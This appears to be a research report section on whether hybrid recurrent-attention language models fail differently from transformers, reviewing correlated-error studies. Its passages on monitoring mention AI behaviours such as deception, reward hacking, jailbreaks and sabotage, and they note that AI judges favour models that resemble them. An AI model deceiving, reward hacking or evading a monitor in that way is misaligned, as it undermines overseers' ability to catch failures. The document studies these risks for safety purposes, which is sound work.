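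### What closed developers disclose

The largest gap in the evidence concerns closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls GPT-4 a transformer-style model and withholds further architectural details, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, use attention in every layer, though half of those layers cover only the most recent 128 tokens. The company's closed models may be built differently.

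Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 does not describe the architecture. The company's 2025 research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku examines attention patterns, so that model has at least some attention layers. Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 call them mixture-of-experts transformers but do not list their layers. All of these models are now old, and a company could also call a hybrid a "transformer".

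Google has published more than the other two about recurrent layers. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described Griffin, a hybrid with two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and tested it with up to 14 billion parameters. Its attention layers cover only a local window, so no layer attends to the full text. Google then released RecurrentGemma, a small family of open-weight models based on Griffin. Its next two main open series, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, used only attention, with some layers limited to short windows. Like MiniMax, Google released a model with a recurrent layer and then left that layer out of later product lines, but this does not show which layers Gemini uses.

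Interconnects put the chance that one of the three leading closed model families uses recurrent layers at about even, and called this "a total guess". Until the developers disclose more, nobody outside those companies can say how far frontier models have adopted these layers. A customer who uses two closed models to check each other also cannot confirm that their architectures differ.

### When attention was the added part

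Attention began as an addition to an established architecture and displaced it within a few years. In a typical neural translation system in 2014, a recurrent encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-size vector, and a recurrent decoder wrote the translation from it. Quality dropped sharply for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the vector was the bottleneck, much as the fixed-size state is in a recurrent model today.

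They kept both recurrent networks but let the decoder look back at a separate vector for each source word. Before it writes word i of the translation, the decoder computes

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Here h_j is the encoder's vector for source word j, and e_ij scores how well that word matches what the decoder is about to write. The decoder uses the weighted average c_i, which is different for each output word, instead of the single fixed vector. A modern attention layer applies the same softmax but computes the scores with dot products, while Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network. Their model could translate "European Economic Area" into French by attending first to "Area", because its French equivalent comes first.

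"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" compared systems with and without attention, trained on the same English and French texts. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one, from 17.8 to 26.8. A system with attention scored 21.5 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, which was still higher than the 50-word system without attention. After further training, the best version reached 28.5, while Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3. The new system beat Moses only on sentences made up entirely of words in its vocabulary, by 36.2 to 35.6.

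For the next three years, recurrent translation systems seemed to have absorbed attention successfully. The combination became the standard method, and by 2016 Baidu and Google had built it into large commercial systems, according to *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). Then, in June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence, as the translation company RWS (2019) explains.

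Supporters of recurrence then borrowed from the transformer. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes RNMT+, a recurrent model with several attention heads and a method of stabilising training inspired by the transformer. *The Best of Both Worlds* reports that hybrids of the two designs did better than RNMT+ on both of the paper's benchmarks.

Recurrence lasted longer in commercial products. Google Translate was still partly recurrent in 2020, three years after the transformer appeared. It had used a recurrent system from 2016, and *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) describes its replacement, another hybrid that paired a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. Google's research suggested that most of the transformer's advantage came from the encoder, while the recurrent decoder was much faster.

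Recurrent layers already make up three-quarters of the mixers in many hybrids, and they could in principle displace attention as attention once displaced recurrence. Attention had repaired a weakness of recurrence, so researchers could remove the recurrence without bringing that weakness back, as long as they found another way to represent word order. Removing attention from today's hybrids would bring the weakness back. A takeover is still possible where exact retrieval matters little, since pure Gated DeltaNet did better than a transformer in the Olmo team's scaling experiments.

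Diversity can hedge against a flaw in one design only if attention-based and purely recurrent models are in use at the same time. If every developer moved to purely recurrent models, all models could share a flaw in recurrence instead of a flaw in attention.

### How a funder could keep an alternative separate

Commercial developers have little reason to maintain a second, weaker system, so a government or foundation might have to pay for one. Hooker similarly thinks that hardware for ideas that are not yet profitable needs sustained public and private funding. A funder could also attach conditions to a grant. The table sets out four possibilities.

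| Condition | What it would help keep separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer collects its own training data | Training data | Different collections of web text overlap, and a smaller one may produce a worse model |
| The developer uses no transformer as a teacher or source of generated text | Learned errors | The web already contains much machine-written text, and generated examples are cheap and useful |
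| The funder can veto a takeover | Organisation | A competitor can hire the staff |
| The licence restricts commercial use of code and weights | Software and trained models | Fewer people use, test and improve the system |

The ban on transformer teachers probably offers the most independence for what a funder would give up. RWKV has trained on text from OpenAI's models, and AI21 on synthetic examples from language models, so even developers of alternatives use such data when nothing prevents it. The funder would have to accept a weaker model or pay people to write more of the examples.

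A veto over takeovers would give limited protection, because larger companies could still hire away staff, as Hochreiter says happened to him. RWKV already has some protection because it has no commercial owner who could sell it. A restrictive licence could harm a project like this, which depends on volunteers to adapt its software to different chips.

None of these conditions stops another company from using a published idea. Copyright covers code and trained weights but not the equations of a layer, so a competent team can write its own version from the paper. A patent could cover some methods, but it expires, applies only in the countries that grant it and is expensive to enforce. Secrecy would work better for a while, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the system fails differently from a transformer, which is the reason for funding it.

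Copying a layer weakens the hedge only indirectly. The original system still exists, but customers can get the same efficiency from a larger company's hybrid, so the original developer loses income and eventually staff. A funder would therefore do better to cover the continuing cost of a separate system than to try to prevent copying.

That cost would rise because the leading models keep growing. The funder would also have to resist improvements that make the system more like a transformer, as Peng did when he left a mechanism for copying earlier text out of RWKV's main models. These sacrifices are worthwhile only if the two kinds of system fail on different occasions.

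## Do hybrids and transformers make the same mistakes?

Two models with the same average score may fail on the same questions or on different ones, and the only way to tell is to compare their answers question by question. Two large studies from 2025 did this for hundreds of language models, nearly all of them transformers. Other researchers have looked inside hybrids to see what each kind of layer does. Neither line of work has yet measured r, the correlation between two models' failures, for a hybrid and a transformer that are otherwise identical, but suitable pairs of models exist.

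### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. If each also picks among the three wrong options at random, they will choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about 1.3% of all questions. Shared failure is the amount by which the observed rates exceed these figures.

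On a test of 3,000 questions, two models with independent errors would both be wrong on about 120 and give the same wrong answer on about 40. The table shows what three common measures would give if the actual counts were 240 and 160.

| Measure | What it counts | If errors are independent | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | Identical answers among the questions both models miss | 0.33 | 0.67 |
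| Error consistency | Questions that both get right or both get wrong, beyond chance | 0 | 0.25 |
| CAPA | Identical answers, right or wrong, beyond chance | 0 | 0.23 |

Error consistency and CAPA use the same formula:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, both models are right on 68% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%, so they succeed or fail together on 76%. Independent models would do so on 64% + 4% = 68%. Error consistency is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. It equals r when two models are equally accurate, as they are here.

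For a backup system, r matters most. If a company instead compares two models' answers and investigates any disagreement, identical wrong answers are the greater danger, because two different wrong answers would still trigger an investigation.

### Errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree on only 12.7% of the questions both got wrong. The average pair agreed on 42%. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

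They then estimated how much agreement rises when two models have something in common. The table shows the agreement these estimates predict for different pairs of models.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Same architecture, different companies, average accuracy | 47% | no data |
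| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate | 45% | 74% |

(In the Hugging Face column, the models also have different architectures unless the row says otherwise.)

The architecture result has little to do with recurrent layers, so it is weaker support for the diversity hedge than it appears. "Architecture" here means the name of the program class that runs the model, such as Llama or Qwen2, and almost all of these classes are transformers. Many models in the sample are adaptations of the same few originals, so two models with the same class name often began with the same weights. The data include one Mamba model and three versions of Jamba, but Kim and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

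They do not report r either, but their averages allow a rough estimate. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to 69% of all questions, and the same wrong answer to 24% of the questions that at least one of them misses. Together with the 60% in the table, these figures imply that each model is wrong on about 29% of questions and that both are wrong on about 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8%, so r is about 0.40. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives about 0.45. Part of this correlation exists because some questions are hard for every model, but that part still weakens a hedge, because the backup is meant to cover cases the main system gets wrong.

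More accurate models agreed on far more of their errors, particularly on HELM, where this held even for models from different companies. This may be partly an artefact of the tests. A good model can rule out the implausible options, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. If the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will both give the true answer and the test will record a shared error. Real convergence is also likely, since the leading developers train on much the same web text.

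Some models from different companies gave nearly identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Customers can compare closed models this way too, because they need only the models' answers. For someone choosing a backup model, the overlap in errors matters more than the architecture, which this comparison can't reveal.

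The same study simulated a job market to see how much variety several models provide. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language-model setups, about 20% got none, roughly the share that five or six firms ranking at random would leave out. The 20 setups' rankings were clearly not independent, though some of the agreement is justified because a weak application should do badly everywhere.

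### When one model supervises another

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and applied it to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that stage. Similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

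This matters for monitoring, where one model checks another's work. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with correlations between similarity and score ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

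Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different errors. Any source of difference, including different data, should bring these benefits, so they are a reason to want variety in general, not specifically in the sequence mixer.

### A Mamba model among transformers

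An appendix to the same paper compares the errors of a pure Mamba model with those of transformers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which also makes the Falcon-H1 hybrids, released Falcon3 as both a Mamba model and a transformer, each with about seven billion parameters. Goel and colleagues compared the two with each other and with transformers from Meta and Mistral. The table shows CAPA scores; higher scores mean more similar answers.

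| Pair | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

The paper concludes that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the Mamba model was most similar to the Falcon3 transformer, which came from the same developer. But the figures support architectural diversity as a hedge more than this conclusion suggests. In every comparison, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama or Mistral as the Falcon3 transformer was. After fine-tuning, transformers from different developers resembled each other more than the two Falcon3 models did.

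Differences in accuracy or confidence could also produce this pattern. More accurate models tend to share more errors, and in the Hugging Face data that Kim and colleagues used, the fine-tuned Falcon3 transformer scored 41% and the Mamba model 34%. Confidence matters because the full version of CAPA uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so it gives low values when models are unsure. Two copies of a model that always split its probability equally between the right option and the same wrong one would score only 0.25 on four-option questions. If the Mamba model was less confident than the transformers, it would look more different from them than it is. Repeating the comparison with only each model's preferred answer would remove this effect.

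The Falcon3 Mamba model also has no attention layers. A hybrid would probably behave more like the transformers, as AI21's did when adding a few attention layers corrected the odd answers that pure Mamba gave on the film-review test.

### How a hybrid looks something up

Research on how hybrids work internally offers some clues about which failures they could share with transformers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked which word was paired with a given one. They studied Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, which use Mamba-2 and have nine recurrent layers for each attention layer.

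The researchers first cut off the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B and added them back in order. The model did no better than guessing until they restored the 20th of its 32 layers, an attention layer. This agrees with earlier findings that attention layers do the retrieving in a hybrid. To see what the recurrent layers contribute, the researchers then ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before that attention layer, at the last token only, from one run into the other. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered the question from the run they had copied from.

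Further tests showed that these three layers mainly determine the attention layer's query. Their recurrent state holds the word to look up, and they pass it to the attention layer, which finds the matching entry. This is compatible with Qiao and colleagues' finding that small hybrids retrieve distant facts even when their recurrent layers cover only recent tokens. The question usually comes at the end of the prompt, so the layers that prepare the query don't need to see further back.

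A hybrid can therefore make errors that involve both mechanisms. If the recurrent state holds the wrong word, attention will retrieve the wrong entry even from an intact cache. Larger models have some protection. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three layers from the 9-billion-parameter model, later layers compensated, and the model still answered every question in the main test correctly. The same operation reduced the smallest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy to 13%.

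In the most surprising experiment, the researchers replaced the query-preparing layers of a Granite model with those of a Qwen model, which comes from a different company. Because the two models represent tokens differently, the researchers added a linear conversion before and after the inserted layers, but they did not change either model's weights. The table shows accuracy on the lookup task.

| Layers from | Inserted into | Own layers removed, nothing inserted | Other model's layers inserted |
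|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B (upper layers cut off) | 35% | 46% |

The last transfer mostly failed compared with the 75% that the shortened Qwen model scored with its own layers. The larger Granite model spreads this work over two groups of layers with an attention layer between them, which makes the work harder to transfer. The other three transfers worked well. Two companies had separately trained different kinds of recurrent layer and ended up with interchangeable parts. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to get independence by pairing two hybrids with different recurrent layers.

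But the task was very simple, and every answer was a single token. Zeng and colleagues did not test a transformer, so they could not tell whether its layers prepare queries similarly. They cite earlier work in which several methods for studying transformers' internals also worked on recurrent models. This is encouraging for people who need to inspect hybrids, and it suggests that the two kinds of network have a fair amount in common.

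### Removing one kind of layer

In the example about Kimi K3, a hybrid's value as a hedge depended on whether each kind of layer could take over when the other failed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested this in two small hybrids by switching off all the attention or all the recurrent parts. The cleaner experiment used Falcon-H1 0.5B, which runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel in every layer, so the researchers could disable one and leave the rest in place.

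| Falcon-H1 0.5B | MMLU | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56.8 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| Without attention | 22.8 | 36.9 | 17.7 |
| Without Mamba-2 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 295 |

Removing either attention or Mamba-2 reduced the model's MMLU score to the level of guessing, though removing Mamba-2 harmed its prediction of ordinary text far more than removing attention did. Neither part could replace the other, which supports the pessimistic version of the example. But a real flaw might disrupt attention only on certain inputs, which is much milder than switching it off everywhere.

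The other hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also collapsed when it lost either kind of layer. This result is harder to interpret because the method removed the feed-forward networks along with the mixers. Removing the same number of layers at random lowered the test scores just as much.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that hybrids may be more robust than transformers to random damage. When they removed six random layers, average perplexity rose about 5,400-fold in the Qwen hybrid and 640,000-fold in a Qwen transformer of similar size. One of the five trials, which removed the network's first layer, accounts for nearly all of the hybrid's average. Perplexity was about 204,000 in that trial and averaged 350 in the other four. With so few trials, the comparison depends heavily on which layers were chosen.

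Hybrids also share the transformer's enormous internal values. Su and colleagues trained small hybrids from scratch with a single attention layer at different depths, and the values always spiked just before that layer. They also measured how much of a spike remains in the recurrent layers between two attention layers. In Gated DeltaNet hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, 18% remained at a layer ratio of 11:1, 27% at 5:1 and 78% at 2:1. The spikes evidently come with softmax attention, so a hybrid could share any transformer fault that depends on them.

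### Failures of safety training

None of these studies tests whether hybrids and transformers share the failures that matter most to a diversity hedge, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), deception, and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). They count errors on multiple-choice questions and in ratings of job applications, and r values from such tests may be a poor guide to sabotage.

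These failures seem likely to be highly correlated between a hybrid and a transformer that have had the same post-training. An attack that exploits one network's internal calculations might transfer less well. Very long conversations could be another exception, because recurrent layers keep only a compressed record of the safety instructions at the beginning. These are guesses, and either architecture could do better in long conversations.

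Researchers proposed unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse. Goel and colleagues note that later work found the two safeguards had similar effects on the model's behaviour. Two architectures with very different designs could likewise behave alike under attack.

Measuring r here would be straightforward in principle. Researchers would give both models the same harmful requests, record which ones each model carried out, and count how often both did. They should be careful about using a third model to score the responses, since its scores may favor whichever model resembles it. If the judge is a transformer, it might undercount the transformer's failures and make the two architectures look more different than they are.

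### Pairs that could answer the question

A useful pair consists of a hybrid and a transformer with the same data, size and training. The table lists four candidates.

| Pair | Parameters | What the models share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 | 7B | Almost everything except the architecture | The developers designed the post-training for the transformer |
| Granite 4.0, hybrid and conventional versions | 3B | Developer, model series and approximate size | A common series name does not guarantee identical data and settings |
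| NVIDIA's hybrid and transformer from 2024 | 8B | 3.5 trillion tokens of data and the training settings | The attention layers also differ, and the models are old |
| Research models used by Su and colleagues | 0.34B and 1.3B | One pretraining recipe for several recurrent layers and ratios | They are too small for difficult tasks |

The Olmo pair is the best starting point because its developers make fully open models. If both versions give the same false answer, researchers can search the training text for its source. The hybrid scores higher on average in knowledge and lower in extended reasoning, but the two models may still miss many of the same questions.

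The reasoning gap also shows why researchers should test the models before and after post-training. If the hybrid makes new errors only after post-training, the cause may be a training recipe that doesn't suit it, which its developers will probably fix. Differences already present after pretraining are more likely to last.

IBM's pair is smaller and needs less hardware to test, since a three-billion-parameter model takes only about 6 GB at two bytes per parameter. Researchers could also use it to make the comparison missing from the lookup experiments, by checking whether the conventional Granite model prepares its queries in a similar way and whether layers from a hybrid would work in it.

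The small research models include pure recurrent models, transformers and hybrids with several layer ratios, all trained with one recipe, so researchers could use them to measure how r changes as the share of attention grows. If even a little attention brings a hybrid's errors close to a transformer's, then the hybrids now in production offer hardly any independence. If r changes gradually instead, developers could accept a somewhat weaker model in return for more independence.

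### The missing experiment

Two transformers with identical designs and data will still make some different mistakes if they start from different random weights. Researchers need to measure this difference as well as the one between the two models in a pair, or they could mistake chance for an effect of the architecture. They also need to test a transformer from another developer to see how much independence a customer can get without changing the architecture.

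The table shows what the results might look like, using invented values of r. Each model is wrong 20% of the time, so by the joint-failure formula both are wrong on 4% + 16% × r of questions.

| Comparison | What differs | r | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and a rerun of it | Random start | 0.70 | 15.2% |
| Transformer and matched hybrid | Random start and architecture | 0.65 | 14.4% |
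| Transformer and another developer's transformer | Random start, data, training and organisation | 0.45 | 11.2% |
| Hybrid and another developer's transformer | All of these | 0.42 | 10.7% |

In this case, changing the architecture would prevent 0.8 percentage points of joint errors, and changing the developer would prevent 4. A company that wanted a backup would then do better to buy a transformer from another developer. If the matched hybrid had an r of 0.45 instead, changing the architecture would prevent as many joint errors as changing the developer, and a funder would have a good reason to support the new architecture.

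The rerun is the expensive part because it requires pretraining a model from scratch. Several reruns would be better than one, since a single result may be unusual by chance. Researchers could repeat the full training several times for the smallest models and repeat only the post-training for the seven-billion-parameter pair. Repeating only the post-training would show how much chance matters in that stage but would miss any differences that arise in pretraining.

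The comparison also has to control for accuracy, since more accurate models tend to share more errors. If the hybrid and the transformer differ in accuracy, researchers can choose a version of each, saved at different points in training, so that the two score the same.

The questions should cover several kinds of failure, because r will probably vary between them. NVIDIA's matched models from 2024 differed sharply on some long-text tasks. Architecture could lower r considerably on such tasks but barely change it on factual questions, where both models learned from the same text. The experiment would be most valuable if it also included harmful requests, documents with hidden instructions, and tasks with an obvious way to cheat.

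Researchers need large tests to detect small differences in how often models fail together. On the 12,032 questions that Kim and colleagues took from Hugging Face, a joint error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a difference of 0.8 points would be near the limit of what researchers could detect. Rare failures require even larger tests. If two models each fail in 1% of cases, 10,000 cases would produce about one joint failure if the failures were independent, two if r were 0.01 and 41 if r were 0.4. With a test of that size, researchers could easily identify two models that usually fail together, but they could not distinguish an r of 0.01 from full independence.
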